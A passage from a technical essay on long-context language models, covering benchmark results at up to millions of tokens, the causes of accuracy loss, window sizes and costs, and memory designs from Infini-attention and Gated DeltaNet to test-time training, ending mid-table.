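Anthropic corrected an ambiguity in the scoring and reworded the BFS prompt for its own models. These changes may explain some of the gap, but not GPT-5.5's drop of about 30 points between the two lengths. The longer problems exceed a million tokens, so customers couldn't run them on Mythos 5.

*Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on the model, reports a BFS score of 80.0 for the range from 256,000 to a million tokens, which is exactly the average of 85.7 and 74.3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 21.4, presumably on the same average, by which Mythos 5 would score 85.3. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so Anthropic more than doubled the score within months without changing the advertised window.

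Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, has no GraphWalks scores. Its only long-context test is ProgramBench, in which the model gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write source code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, in sessions that sometimes filled the whole million-token window. The task is closer to real work than a list of random strings. But Anthropic doesn't break the score down by length, and a model that forgets something about the program can run it again.

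Nearly all the evidence at the longest lengths comes from the companies that sell the models. SubQ Savant averaged 92.6% over RULER's 13 tasks at four million tokens. For comparison, the survey reports that only two models on RULER's own leaderboard scored above 90% at 128,000 tokens, and the better of them scored 95.1%. Savant's average doesn't show how well it combines facts. It must have averaged at least 81% on the five tasks that aren't needle tasks, since even perfect scores on the other eight wouldn't otherwise bring the total to 92.6%. But a model could reach the same total with 4% on the multi-hop task and 100% on everything else. The separate scores for Fern 0.1, released in October 2026 with its ten-million-token window, show how large the gap between finding facts and combining them can be. Fern scored 100% with a single needle, 90% with multiple keys and 45% on multi-hop questions.

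### Finding one fact and combining several

Some of this gap arises because errors compound across lookups. If a model finds the right passage 90% of the time and a question takes five lookups in a row, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. It would take seven or eight lookups for the success rate to fall to 45%. If Fern's questions needed fewer lookups than that, the model had trouble combining passages as well as finding them.

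Reasoning models can reduce this trouble by writing down intermediate results. Once the model has written "X2 is 12345", that fact is near the end of the context, and the next hop is an ordinary search for one passage. Magic's reported results for its model LTM-2-mini are consistent with this. With written reasoning, the model's recall at 100 million tokens was between 85% and 95% on chains of random strings one to six hops long, and the number of hops made almost no difference. But Magic had trained the model on this kind of task, so the result doesn't show that it could connect a remark in one meeting with a decision in another.

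GraphWalks is a partial exception to the pattern. All four models score higher on parents than on BFS at both lengths. But with the longer text, GPT-5.5's scores fell by similar amounts on both tasks, 31.6 points on parents and 28.3 on BFS, and Opus 4.8's two losses were also similar. The parents task takes only one step, but the model has to find every connection to the given point rather than a single fact, and those connections can be anywhere in the list.

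Accuracy seems to fall less with context length when the questions are about ordinary documents. On LongBench Pro, a test of document understanding that the survey also covers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5 at 8,000 tokens and 71.8 at 256,000. Its predecessor, LongBench v2, has questions on code repositories and long dialogues as well as documents, and Savant scored 68% on it, against a human baseline of 53.7%. In ordinary documents, important points tend to recur, and other passages rarely look exactly like the right one.

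### Why accuracy falls

One explanation is that models get too little training at long lengths. The other is that every added token is a distractor that competes for attention. In very long windows, more training could fix the first problem, but the second would get worse with every token.

Competition from ordinary tokens grows slowly with context length. To get half of the attention, a token needs a score of about 14 among a million others and about 16 among ten million, and a model could learn to produce these slightly higher scores. But higher scores don't help the model choose between near-copies. If eight poems about tapirs match the query equally well, each gets at most an eighth of the attention, and the model has to tell them apart by their order. This may be why MRCR is so much harder than finding a single needle.

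The parents scores are good evidence that distractors don't set a fixed limit. At 256,000 tokens, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 are both close to perfect (99.3 and 99.96). At a million tokens, tested on the same lists with the same number of distractors, they score 83.3 and 97.5. So whatever changed between the two models helped specifically with length. Anthropic doesn't say what changed, but it may have been more training on long texts, a larger model or longer reasoning.

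On MRCR at a million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.8%. But Sonnet 4.5 scored even lower at 256,000 tokens (10.8%), so length can't have been its main problem, and the gain is weaker evidence of progress in handling longer inputs than it looks.

Du, Tian and colleagues tested the role of distractors more directly in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They gave five models maths, coding and comprehension problems, padded to make the inputs longer, and looked at cases in which the models could still retrieve all the relevant text. Performance still fell by 13.9% to 85%. It also fell when the padding was blank space, and even when the researchers masked the padding so that the models couldn't attend to it. Masked padding can't distract the models, so something else must cause the loss in that condition. Unfamiliar distances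 between tokens are a plausible cause. However, the inputs were far shorter than a million tokens, and the relative importance of the causes may be different at that length.

Both explanations are probably partly right. A cleaner test would be to train two otherwise identical models on different numbers of long texts, then vary the number of near-copies in the input while keeping its length fixed. If the model trained on more long texts did better with few near-copies but no better with many, more such training wouldn't be enough.

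Long records of work also contain the model's own mistakes, a problem that none of these tests measure. Epoch AI mentions Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending machine business. Some went off course and lost large sums well before their windows were full. Epoch AI also observes that models in long conversations can give too much weight to earlier errors, so users prefer to start a new chat. More accurate retrieval wouldn't help, because the model would retrieve the errors too.

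### Have windows kept growing?

The leading companies have converged on context windows of about one million tokens, although in 2025 Epoch AI estimated that context lengths were growing 30-fold per year. At that pace, a window of one million tokens in 2025 would have become 30 million in 2026. Epoch expected large effects even if growth continued at a fraction of that pace. Google first offered a million in February 2024, and later two million. Anthropic stayed at 200,000 until August 2025, when it began a limited trial of a million, which it made generally available in March 2026. OpenAI reached a million with GPT-4.1, dropped to 256,000 with GPT-5.2, and returned to a million with GPT-5.4.

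The largest windows haven't grown much either. Meta advertised a ten-million-token window for Llama 4 in 2025, the same size as Fern's. Subquadratic offered twelve million tokens in May 2026, but Savant starts at four million. Dotson (2026) reported on the technology news site SiliconANGLE that the company's chief executive, Alex Whedon, wants customers to get used to that length first.

Usable context length has grown much faster than advertised length. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.0% on MRCR with eight needles at 128,000 tokens. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.0% at a million tokens, about eight times the length. The comparison is rough because different companies ran the two tests, but GraphWalks scores also rose quickly in the same year.

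Cost is one reason advertised windows stopped growing. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window but chose not to release it because it was too expensive to run. Demand also seems low so far. Whedon told Dotson that the companies Subquadratic works with typically stay between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, even when the model accepts a million. Anthropic also stayed within this range when it tested Mythos 5 on difficult web searches, having the model replace its history with a shorter version at 200,000 tokens.

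How much experience fits in a million tokens depends on how it is recorded. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads and thinks roughly 100,000 tokens of text per workday. At that rate, a one-million-token window holds ten workdays, and Fern's ten-million-token window holds 100. If the record is two screenshots per second, the smaller window holds about half an hour and the larger about five and a half hours.

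### The cost and delay of a full window

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) sets the price at $8 per million input tokens, so filling the window once costs about $8. An agent resends its whole context at every step, but Anthropic keeps the KV cache and discounts tokens already in it by 98%. Each further step on a full window costs 16 cents, or $80 for 500 steps, plus the cost of whatever the model writes.

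GPT-6.2 Astra has the same basic price, but the price of all input doubles once a request exceeds 272,000 tokens. A request with 272,000 tokens costs $2.18, and one with 273,000 costs $4.37. The largest possible input, 922,000 tokens, costs $14.75 the first time. Reading it from the cache then costs 74 cents per step, or about $369 over 500 steps, before any charge for storing it.

Savant takes 10 seconds to begin its answer with a million tokens of input and 45 seconds with four million. The delay grows 4.5-fold when the input grows fourfold, whereas the number of comparisons in full attention would grow sixteenfold. If the delay grew in proportion to the input beyond four million tokens, Savant would need 19 minutes to begin its answer with 100 million tokens and about 31 hours with ten billion. Reading ten billion tokens once would cost $80,000 at Fable 5.2's price per token.

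## Writing the past into a fixed-size state: Infini-attention to Gated DeltaNet

The theoretical limit on how much a fixed-size state can recall is fairly high, but actual designs recall far less. Most progress since 2019 has come from better rules for writing to the state and erasing from it.

### From a compressed queue to an unbounded memory

Some early long-text models kept the vectors of recent tokens in a queue and dropped the oldest when the queue was full. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (Rae, Potapenko and colleagues, 2019) added a second queue. When vectors left the first queue, the model merged each pair of neighbours into one vector and stored it in the second, where attention could still read it. With 512 exact and 512 compressed vectors, each layer covered 1,536 past tokens using 1,024 vectors.

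On old books, the model reached a perplexity of 33.6, against 36.3 for a model with 1,024 exact vectors. Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely words, so at 33.6 the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 33.6 words. In a separate experiment on Wikipedia text, compression worked best when the researchers trained the compressor to preserve what attention read from the old vectors, not the vectors themselves. But the second queue also had a limited length, and the model lost everything older than what the queue held.

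Munkhdalai, Faruqui and Gopal (2024), in *Leave No Context Behind*, removed the end of the queue. Their method at Google, Infini-attention, splits a text into segments of 2,048 tokens and uses ordinary attention within each. Before it discards a segment, it writes the keys and values into a matrix $S$:

$$S\leftarrow S+v_t\,\phi(k_t)^{\top},\qquad z\leftarrow z+\phi(k_t)$$

The product $v_t\,\phi(k_t)^{\top}$ is a table in which each entry multiplies one number from the value with one number from the key. The model adds this table to the existing one, so $S$ never gets larger. The function $\phi$ makes every number in the key positive, and $z$ is a running total of the keys. To read the memory with a query $q$, the model computes

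$$\text{memory}(q)=\frac{S\,\phi(q)}{z\cdot\phi(q)}=\frac{\sum_t \big(\phi(k_t)\cdot\phi(q)\big)\,v_t}{\sum_t \phi(k_t)\cdot\phi(q)}$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of all past values, as in full attention, but each weight is a plain product without the exponential. This method, called linear attention, lets the model add up the tokens before the query arrives. Its weights are less sharp because there is no exponential to widen the gaps between scores. In full attention, a token with a score of 4 gets 55 times the weight of one with a score of 0. Finally, each attention head has a learned gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its output comes from the memory and how much from the current segment.

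### What Infini-attention achieved

Munkhdalai and colleagues' small test models had 12 layers with 8 heads each, and each head stored $S$ and $z$ as 128 × 129 numbers, or 1.6 million across the whole model. That is 114 times fewer than in a model that stored the exact keys and values of 65,000 tokens in one layer. Infini-attention still had the lower perplexity, 9.65 against 11.37 on books and 2.24 against 2.26 on mathematics papers. A version with eight billion weights summarised books of up to 500,000 tokens and scored 18.5 for word overlap with reference summaries, compared with 17.2 for the best earlier system.

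The best-known result comes from a million-token needle test, in which a one-billion-weight model had to report a number, the passkey, hidden in filler text. After 400 training steps on passkey examples of 5,000 tokens, the version with the better write rule found the passkey every time, wherever it was. Without those 400 steps, the same version scored 97% when the passkey was near the end, but 7% near the start and 6% in the middle. The score is the share of tokens the model got right, so if each digit is a token, guessing would give about 10%.

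The filler was also easy, just a few short sentences ("The grass is green. The sky is blue.") repeated thousands of times. The result shows that a fixed-size state can carry one fact over a very long distance if the model was trained on that exact task, but it is weak evidence that the state can hold a realistic amount of experience.

### Failed and partial replications

Hugging Face's *A failed experiment* (2024) describes an attempt to give Llama 3 8B a million-token context in this way. Hugging Face first trained a 200-million-weight model from scratch. That model continued texts on the right topic, so it was evidently using the memory, but it couldn't reproduce exact content. Llama 3 8B then failed to find a needle in any segment but the current one.

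Hugging Face traced part of the failure to the gates. About 95% of them had stayed near 0.5, where they started, because the learning rate was far too low to move them. The engineers raised the rate for the gates, removed a setting that pulled them back towards 0.5, and trained a small model on 16 short segments so that it used its memory more often during training. The gates then spread out between 0 and 1, and the model recalled some needles from earlier segments. Its recall was still unreliable and got worse with each additional compression. Hugging Face recommended spreading the cache over many chips and rescaling positions instead.

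Hugging Face's results conflict less with Google's than they seem to. Google's model also failed to find early passkeys until the researchers trained it on passkey examples, a step Hugging Face doesn't describe. Hugging Face also reports a bug that garbled the attention output while the loss kept falling, so implementation errors may explain some of its difficulties.

*Probing the Limits of Compressive Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did include training on needle examples. It compared two models with 300 million weights, one with Infini-attention and one without the memory. At 16,384 tokens, Infini-attention found 45% of the passkeys at the start of the text and the other model found 14%, but neither found any elsewhere. The researchers attribute the failures to repeated compression, but the model without the memory compressed nothing and failed at the same positions, so compression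 can't be the whole explanation. Too little training on long text is a likelier one, since half of the training documents were shorter than 418 tokens and each segment held 1,024.

A later reimplementation had more favourable results. In *Towards Compressive and Scalable Recurrent Memory*, Song, Kai and colleagues (2026) trained several memory designs under the same conditions. Infini-attention had a lower perplexity on mathematics papers (2.95) than a model without long-term memory (3.32). The memory therefore helps with prediction, where knowing a paper's topic and notation is already useful, but recalling one exact fact is much harder.

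### Why similar keys interfere

Two stored pairs can show the difficulty. Suppose the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ have the values 5 and 2. Both keys have length 1, so the model can read without dividing by $z$, and it can also leave out $\phi$. Each value is a single number, so the state is a single row.

The first write gives $5\times(1,0)=(5,0)$. The second adds $2\times(0.6,0.8)=(1.2,1.6)$, so the state becomes $(6.2,1.6)$. Reading with the first key returns $6.2\times1+1.6\times0=6.2$ instead of 5, and reading with the second returns $6.2\times0.6+1.6\times0.8=5.0$ instead of 2.

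The errors come from the overlap between the keys, which is their product, $0.6\times1+0.8\times0=0.6$. Each reading returns the right value plus 0.6 times the other value. In general, for keys of length 1,

$$S\,k_j=v_j+\sum_{i\neq j}(k_i\cdot k_j)\,v_i$$

The extra terms disappear only if all keys are perpendicular to one another. A space with 128 dimensions can hold at most 128 such keys. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) calls collisions inevitable once a text has more tokens than the space has dimensions.

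Keys that point in random directions typically overlap by only about 0.09 in 128 dimensions, but the overlaps add up. With plain addition and unrelated values, the combined error is about as large as a stored value after 128 pairs and 88 times as large after a million. A model can tolerate some error because the result only has to be closer to the right token than to any other, which is how a trained block of this size can handle the roughly 455 pairs that Lindqvist and Orvieto's measurements imply. In Infini-attention, $\phi$ makes all the numbers in the keys and queries positive, so no two keys are perpendicular and every stored value affects every reading.

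### The delta rule

A better write rule first checks what the state already returns for the new key, then writes only the difference:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

This is the delta rule, which goes back to a 1960 paper by Widrow and others. The number $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model writes. The model computes it from the current token.

With $\beta_t=1$, the first write in the example gives $(5,0)$ as before. Reading this state with the second key gives $5\times0.6=3$, but the correct value is 2, so the error is −1. The model adds $-1\times(0.6,0.8)$, and the state becomes $(4.4,-0.8)$. The second key then returns exactly 2, and the first returns 4.4 instead of 5. With this setting, the state always returns the newest value exactly, and older values lose accuracy the more their keys overlap with new ones.

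The state can store both pairs exactly, since the row $(5,-1.25)$ returns 5 and 2. The delta rule would approach this row if the two pairs kept recurring. If the first pair appeared once more, the readings would be 5.0 and 2.36, and each further round would make the errors smaller. Recall therefore depends on how often a fact appears as well as on the size of the state, and a fact that appears only once, early in a long text, is the hardest to recall.

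Each write also depends on the result of the previous one, which makes the rule slow on chips built to do many calculations at once. A 2024 algorithm solved this by processing whole chunks of tokens with a few large matrix multiplications. The resulting model, DeltaNet, did well on artificial recall tasks but only moderately on real ones. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because it changes one association at a time and cannot quickly clear out a finished topic.

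### The forgetting gate

Mamba 2, a recurrent design from 2024, has a quick way to clear the state but no error correction. It multiplies the whole state by a number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, which it computes from the current token, and then adds the new pair as in plain linear attention. Everything in the state fades at the same rate, whether or not it is still useful. Gated DeltaNet, the design by Yang and colleagues, combines this gate with the delta rule:

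$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-\alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

If $\alpha_t$ is close to 1, this is the ordinary delta rule, and if it is close to 0, the model erases almost everything and starts again. The table shows the example with each rule, with $\beta_t=1$ and, where there is a gate, $\alpha_t=0.5$ at the second write:

| Write rule | State after both writes | First key reads (true value 5) | Second key reads (true value 2) |
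| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain addition | (6.2, 1.6) | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Mamba 2 | (3.7, 1.6) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Delta rule | (4.4, −0.8) | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | (2.8, 0.4) | 2.8 | 2.0 |

In this example the gate only does harm, because both pairs still matter. It helps when the old pair has become irrelevant and would otherwise keep interfering with new ones. With 1.3 billion weights, Gated DeltaNet outperformed Mamba 2 and DeltaNet at language modelling and recall, including most needle tests.

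Forgetting by multiplication is a severe constraint over months of experience. A gate that averages 0.999 leaves 37% of a stored value after a thousand tokens and less than 0.01% after ten thousand. The gate would have to average about 0.9999993 to keep half of the value after a million tokens. A model can learn to keep some gates almost fully open, but then old material accumulates and interferes again.

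### Mixing in some full attention

In hybrid models, the layers with a fixed-size state carry topic, style and recent developments using little compute and memory, while the full-attention layers can still look up any individual token. Zhou's small experiments suggested that even a little full attention helps a lot.

Kimi Linear, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has three layers with a fixed-size state for every layer with full attention. The state layers use a version of Gated DeltaNet that gives each dimension of the key its own forgetting rate. Because only a quarter of the layers keep a KV cache, the cache is up to 75% smaller than with full attention in every layer, and the company reports up to six times faster text generation at a million tokens. The 48-billion-weight model scored 84.3 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, higher than a full-attention model the company trained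 in the same way.

A hybrid therefore loses little or no accuracy at this length, but its memory still grows in proportion to the text. If Llama-3-8B had full attention in only a quarter of its layers, 100 million tokens would take up 3.3 terabytes instead of 13.1. The same hardware could then hold four times as much text, which is valuable, but ten billion tokens would still need about 330 terabytes.

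### MiniMax's return to full attention

The company MiniMax tried hybrids at a larger scale and then gave them up. Its model *MiniMax-M1*, a version of an earlier model with 456 billion weights, had a window of a million tokens. According to *INTERLEAVED ATTENTION*, an article on a personal site, that earlier generation had seven layers of "lightning attention", a form of linear attention, for every layer of full attention. In October 2025 MiniMax released M2, which uses full attention in all 62 layers. Its window is 196,608 tokens, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

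MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* explains that the company's hybrids matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks" that those benchmarks hadn't revealed. MiniMax built its own tests for this weakness and used them to improve the hybrid, but such tests may miss other weaknesses that appear only in a still larger model. There was also a practical obstacle, because full attention has had years of software engineering, while linear attention still lacked basics such as a safe way to store the state in low-precision numbers.

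This is a serious warning, because we would expect a memory that blurs individual facts to be weak at multi-hop tasks. However, it applies more to lightning attention than to newer designs. In Yang and colleagues' classification, lightning attention adds pairs without correcting errors and forgets at a rate that doesn't depend on the text. MiniMax's model also had seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, while Kimi Linear has three. But Kimi Linear is about a tenth of the size, so its good results don't rule out the weakness at MiniMax's scale. The blogger tscholak, whose team builds hybrids, argues that MiniMax's reasoning strengthens the case for hybrids.

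MiniMax has since moved away from full attention again, though not back to a fixed-size state. VentureBeat reported that its next series, M3, would use sparse attention. Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) dates the first diagram of the mechanism to 26 May 2026. The diagram shows speedups of 9.7 times for reading and 15.6 times for writing at a million tokens. Sparse attention keeps the ability to look up any token but gives up the memory saving of a fixed-size state.

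Other developers' designs vary. Tan and colleagues examined 59 model releases from 14 families up to September 2026 and found that designs mixing layer types had become more common. They also compared 11 of the strongest open models and concluded that looking up individual tokens has a lasting role.

### Elastic Memory: the past as a curve

Infini-attention ties the size of its memory to the size of the attention heads, so a designer can't simply add more. Song and colleagues' own design, Elastic Memory (February 2026), removes this restriction. It treats each number in the keys and values as a signal that changes over time and approximates its whole history with a polynomial:

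$$f(x)\approx\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}c_n\,g_n(x)$$

Here $x$ is a position in the text, the $g_n$ are fixed curves of increasing complexity, and the state stores only the coefficients $c_n$. More coefficients give a more detailed curve. A simple update adjusts the coefficients after each block of tokens. To read the memory, the model evaluates the curves at a set of past positions, which yields approximate keys and values for ordinary attention.

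The researchers trained models with 100 million weights on documents of 32,768 tokens. On mathematics papers, Elastic Memory reached a perplexity of 2.92, slightly better than the 2.94 of a model that kept exact keys and values in a memory 16 times as large. On only the tokens that depend strongly on distant text, the larger exact memory did better, scoring 2.48 against 2.56 for the better version of Elastic Memory. Infini-attention scored 2.74 with the same amount of memory as Elastic Memory, so the curve still improves on the older rule.

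A polynomial follows gradual changes well, but a single surprising token is an abrupt change. As the text gets longer, the same number of coefficients also has to cover more of it. So the method probably records the general course of a text better than a single remark in it.

### Key-Value Means: a state that grows slowly

Another option is to let the state grow, but more slowly than the text. Key-Value Means (May 2026), the design by Goldstein and colleagues that keeps $16\sqrt{N}$ compressed entries for $N$ tokens, does this in four steps:

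1. The model keeps the most recent few hundred tokens exactly.
2. When a block of 256 tokens leaves this window, the model compares each of its keys with the keys of the existing entries.
3. If the state is due to grow, the tokens least like any existing entry become new entries.
4. The model merges each remaining token into the entry with the most similar key, which then holds a weighted mean of everything merged into it.

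This deals with interference more directly than a matrix does. Unusual tokens get their own entries, and repeated material shares entries. Goldstein and colleagues trained models with 350 million weights on texts of 8,000 tokens, then hid a long random identifier in an essay. The table shows the percentage of identifiers the models found, and the last column shows their average over the full RULER test. RWKV-7 is a recurrent model with a fixed-size state.

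| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | RULER at 4,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention | 98.2 | 72.2 | 37.6 | 5.8 | 47.2 |
| Key-Value Means, growing | 97.6 | 95.0 | 77.6 | 36.6 | 38.6 |
| Key-Value Means, 256 entries | 69.6 | 18.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 33.2 |
| RWKV-7 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 19.6 |

The growing state clearly beats both fixed ones. It also beats full attention beyond 8,000 tokens, but that is weak evidence of better memory, because the full-attention model still had the identifier in its cache. That model probably failed because the distances were longer than any in its training. Key-Value Means avoids this problem by removing positions from old keys. On RULER, which includes harder tasks than finding one identifier, full attention was still well ahead.

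At 32,768 tokens, the growing version wrote 7.9 times as fast as full attention, measured on the attention step alone. An average entry at that length represents about 11 tokens. This rises to about 62 tokens per entry at a million tokens and 6,250 at ten billion, so results at 32,000 tokens are a poor guide to how the method would perform with months of experience.

### Residual vectors: two million tokens, one fact at a time

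The longest test is in *Residual Vector-based Reconstruction as Long-Context Recall Regardless of Context Window Size* (Ryu, Piao and Kim, September 2026). The method stores selected sentences as vectors outside the model and doesn't change the model's weights. It first picks out sentences that contain names, numbers or identifiers, and files each under a short label, such as "Sandra". For each sentence, it then runs 40 to 60 steps of gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model write out the sentence when the vector is added inside the model at the prompt "Recall the fact about Sandra (1):". When a question arrives, the system looks up matching labels, has the model regenerate up to 24 sentences, and puts them into the context with the question.

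On texts of two million tokens, the method correctly answered eight of 12 questions about a single fact. Each model was asked only three to five of these questions, and scores ranged from 50% to 80%. Simpler methods, such as keeping only the end of the text, scored zero or close to it. Across all lengths from 128,000 tokens up, the method correctly answered 48 of 55 single-fact questions, which is better evidence because the sample is larger.

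When a question required two facts, the method got only 11 of 32 right at these lengths. In eight of the failures it didn't look up the right label, in three it reconstructed a sentence badly, and in seven the model had the facts and still answered wrongly. The remaining three have no recorded cause. Better storage would therefore fix only a small share of the failures. The lookup also depends heavily on wording. Of eight questions that shared few words with the source, the method answered one and ordinary retrieval of text passages answered seven.

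It's also unclear what the vectors add. For Llama-3.1-8B, each sentence takes 18,432 numbers, or about 37 kilobytes at two bytes per number. That is much less than the sentence's KV cache, but over a thousand times more than the 27 bytes of "Sandra moved to the garden." as text. Since the model regenerates the sentence word for word and then reads it again, a plain text file with the same labels would serve the same purpose without the two to three million optimisation steps that a full store of 49,152 facts requires.

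## Updating weights while reading: TTT-E2E

A model's own weights can serve as its fixed-size state. Training already packs trillions of tokens into them, and a model can keep doing this with what it reads after release. In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights by gradient descent on the text it is reading. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model of this kind, TTT-E2E, and tests it on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. TTT-E2E predicts the next token better than a model with full attention, and its computation per token stays constant. But it can recall almost no exact detail from outside its attention window.

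### The inner and outer loops

As in ordinary training, TTT-E2E predicts each token $t$ of the text it reads, and the error gives a loss $\ell_t$. After every batch of $b$ = 1,000 tokens, it takes one gradient step:

$$W_i=W_{i-1}-\eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t\in\text{batch }i}\nabla\ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here $W_i$ is the weights after batch $i$, the gradient $\nabla\ell_t$ gives the effect of each weight on the loss, and $\eta$ sets the step size. A text of 128,000 tokens takes 128 steps. If "Marlow" often follows "Captain" in the first chapter of a novel, these steps make "Marlow" more likely to follow "Captain" in later chapters, even when the first chapter is no longer in the attention window.

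This inner loop is an old idea known as dynamic evaluation, and it achieves little by itself. Tandon and colleagues tried it on a toy model without attention, which could see only the current token. They updated its weights after every token of a 128-token text. The updates barely lowered the loss when the model started from ordinary weights, but when it started from weights trained for such updates, it did almost as well as a model with full attention.

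An outer loop trains these starting weights, $W_0$. Ordinary training looks for weights that predict well as they are, but TTT-E2E needs weights that predict well after the updates. The outer loop therefore runs the inner loop on every training text and measures

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_i\sum_{t\in\text{batch }i}\ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Each token's loss depends on the weights the model had when it reached that token. The outer loop then changes $W_0$ to lower the total. For a token in the second batch, the chain rule gives

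$$\frac{\partial\,\ell_t(W_1)}{\partial W_0}=(I-\eta H)\,\nabla\ell_t(W_1)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the first batch's loss. The factor $\nabla\ell_t(W_1)$ is the ordinary gradient at the updated weights. The factor in brackets is there because changing $W_0$ also changes the step from $W_0$ to $W_1$. The outer loop must therefore compute gradients of gradients, which makes training expensive.

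### Which weights change

The model uses the same weights for all tokens in a batch, so those weights contain no information about earlier tokens in that batch. The model gets this information through attention, with a sliding window of 8,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues found that batches larger than 1,000 tokens clearly raised the loss, while smaller ones used the hardware poorly and made training unstable.

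A transformer consists of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. TTT-E2E updates only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks (8 of 32 in the largest model). Updating the attention layers as well made the outer loop unstable. Choosing the last blocks saves computation because the gradient only has to travel back from the model's output through those blocks.

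Updates could also overwrite what the model learned in training, so each updated block has a second MLP that doesn't change while the model reads. The researchers made the MLPs narrower to keep the total number of weights the same.

The paper also varies how many layers are updated in a model with 760 million weights and 24 layers. With only one or three updated layers, the model fell behind full attention as the context grew to 128,000 tokens. With six it kept up, and with twelve it did about as well as with six. Updating a quarter of the layers is therefore enough at this length, but six layers are probably too few at some greater length, just as three are too few at 128,000 tokens. The compute per token is constant for a given number of updated weights, but months of experience might require updating many more weights.

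### TTT layers, Titans and Nested Learning

Earlier forms of test-time training gave each layer its own exercise. In a TTT layer, a 2024 design that replaces attention, a small network $g$ learns to predict each token's value from its key by taking gradient steps on

$$\lVert g(k_t;W)-v_t\rVert^2$$

The layer reads from this memory by feeding a query into $g$. If $g$ is a single matrix, the gradient step is the delta rule.

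Titans, a design from Google, uses a network of several layers for $g$ and changes the update. Waide and Lieck (2026), in *Decision Titan*, write it as

$$s_t=\gamma_t s_{t-1}-\eta_t\nabla\ell_t,\qquad W_t=(1-\alpha_t)W_{t-1}+s_t$$

The term $s_t$ carries over part of the previous steps, so a token that causes a large update also affects later writes. The forgetting gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks the old weights. The model computes $\alpha_t$, $\gamma_t$ and $\eta_t$ from the current token. Nested Learning, a 2025 proposal by some of the same researchers, treats a whole model as a set of learners that update at different rates. Tandon and colleagues group it with Titans because its memory also learns to predict values from keys.

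Waide and Lieck gave a Titans memory to a small agent that had to repeat a list of ten instructions after a delay. The agent did almost perfectly when each instruction came with a numbered label and the label appeared again when it was time to repeat that instruction. When it got only a general signal to start, it made between five and six mistakes. This kind of memory works much better if the query resembles the stored key.

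TTT-E2E replaces the separate exercises with a single next-token loss at the end of the network, because a layer can get better at reproducing its values without helping the model predict text. In a comparison of 760-million-weight models on 8,000-token texts, the loss was 2.827 without test-time training, 2.818 with the key-value exercise, and 2.806 after switching to next-token loss. The final design reached 2.805. It updates fewer but larger MLPs, so it has five times as many updated weights and reads twice as fast.

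### Loss at up to 128,000 tokens

For the main experiment, Tandon and colleagues trained models with three billion weights on 164 billion tokens of web text, in pieces of 8,000 tokens. They then fine-tuned a separate copy on books for each context length, using 5% as many tokens as in the first stage. TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention at every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, by about the same margin. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, which the researchers combined with the same 8,000-token window, fell further behind full attention as the context grew.

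Some of the competing models' decline is a side effect of the training. Each fine-tuning batch contains fewer texts when the texts are longer, which makes the updates noisier. Tandon and colleagues give this as the reason the loss of these models rose in absolute terms beyond 32,000 tokens. The noisier updates affected all the models, but those that could use the additional context gained enough from it to compensate.

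TTT-E2E read 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention on an H100 chip. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* says it was 35 times as fast at two million tokens, but the researchers report only speed at that length, not loss. The 760-million-weight version takes 0.0086 seconds per 1,000 tokens. At that rate, one chip could read ten billion tokens in about 24 hours, but nobody has shown that the model would still benefit from the text after ten million updates.

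It is also uncertain whether TTT-E2E would keep its advantage in loss over full attention in a much larger model. The advantage shrank as the models grew to 760 million weights and as the training data grew to 48 billion tokens. Beyond those points it was nearly level, though it still declined slightly as the models got larger. Gated DeltaNet's advantage followed the same pattern, so the cause may be that full attention does poorly with little training.

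TTT-E2E also updates its weights on text it has written, which could reinforce its own mistakes. To check this, the researchers had it continue book excerpts for 8,000 tokens, or about eight updates. The results were easier for a separate model, Qwen-3-8B, to predict than continuations written with full attention. That is mildly reassuring, but predictable text isn't necessarily good, and eight updates are too few to reveal a slow drift.

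### Needle scores and the window

Three needle tests measured whether the same three-billion-weight models, after fine-tuning at 128,000 tokens, could find an item hidden in a text. The item was a passkey in the easiest test, a number in another, and a long random identifier in the third. The table shows the percentage of items each model found.

| Model | Passkey, 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | Number, 128,000 | Identifier, 128,000 |
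| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 86 | 64 |
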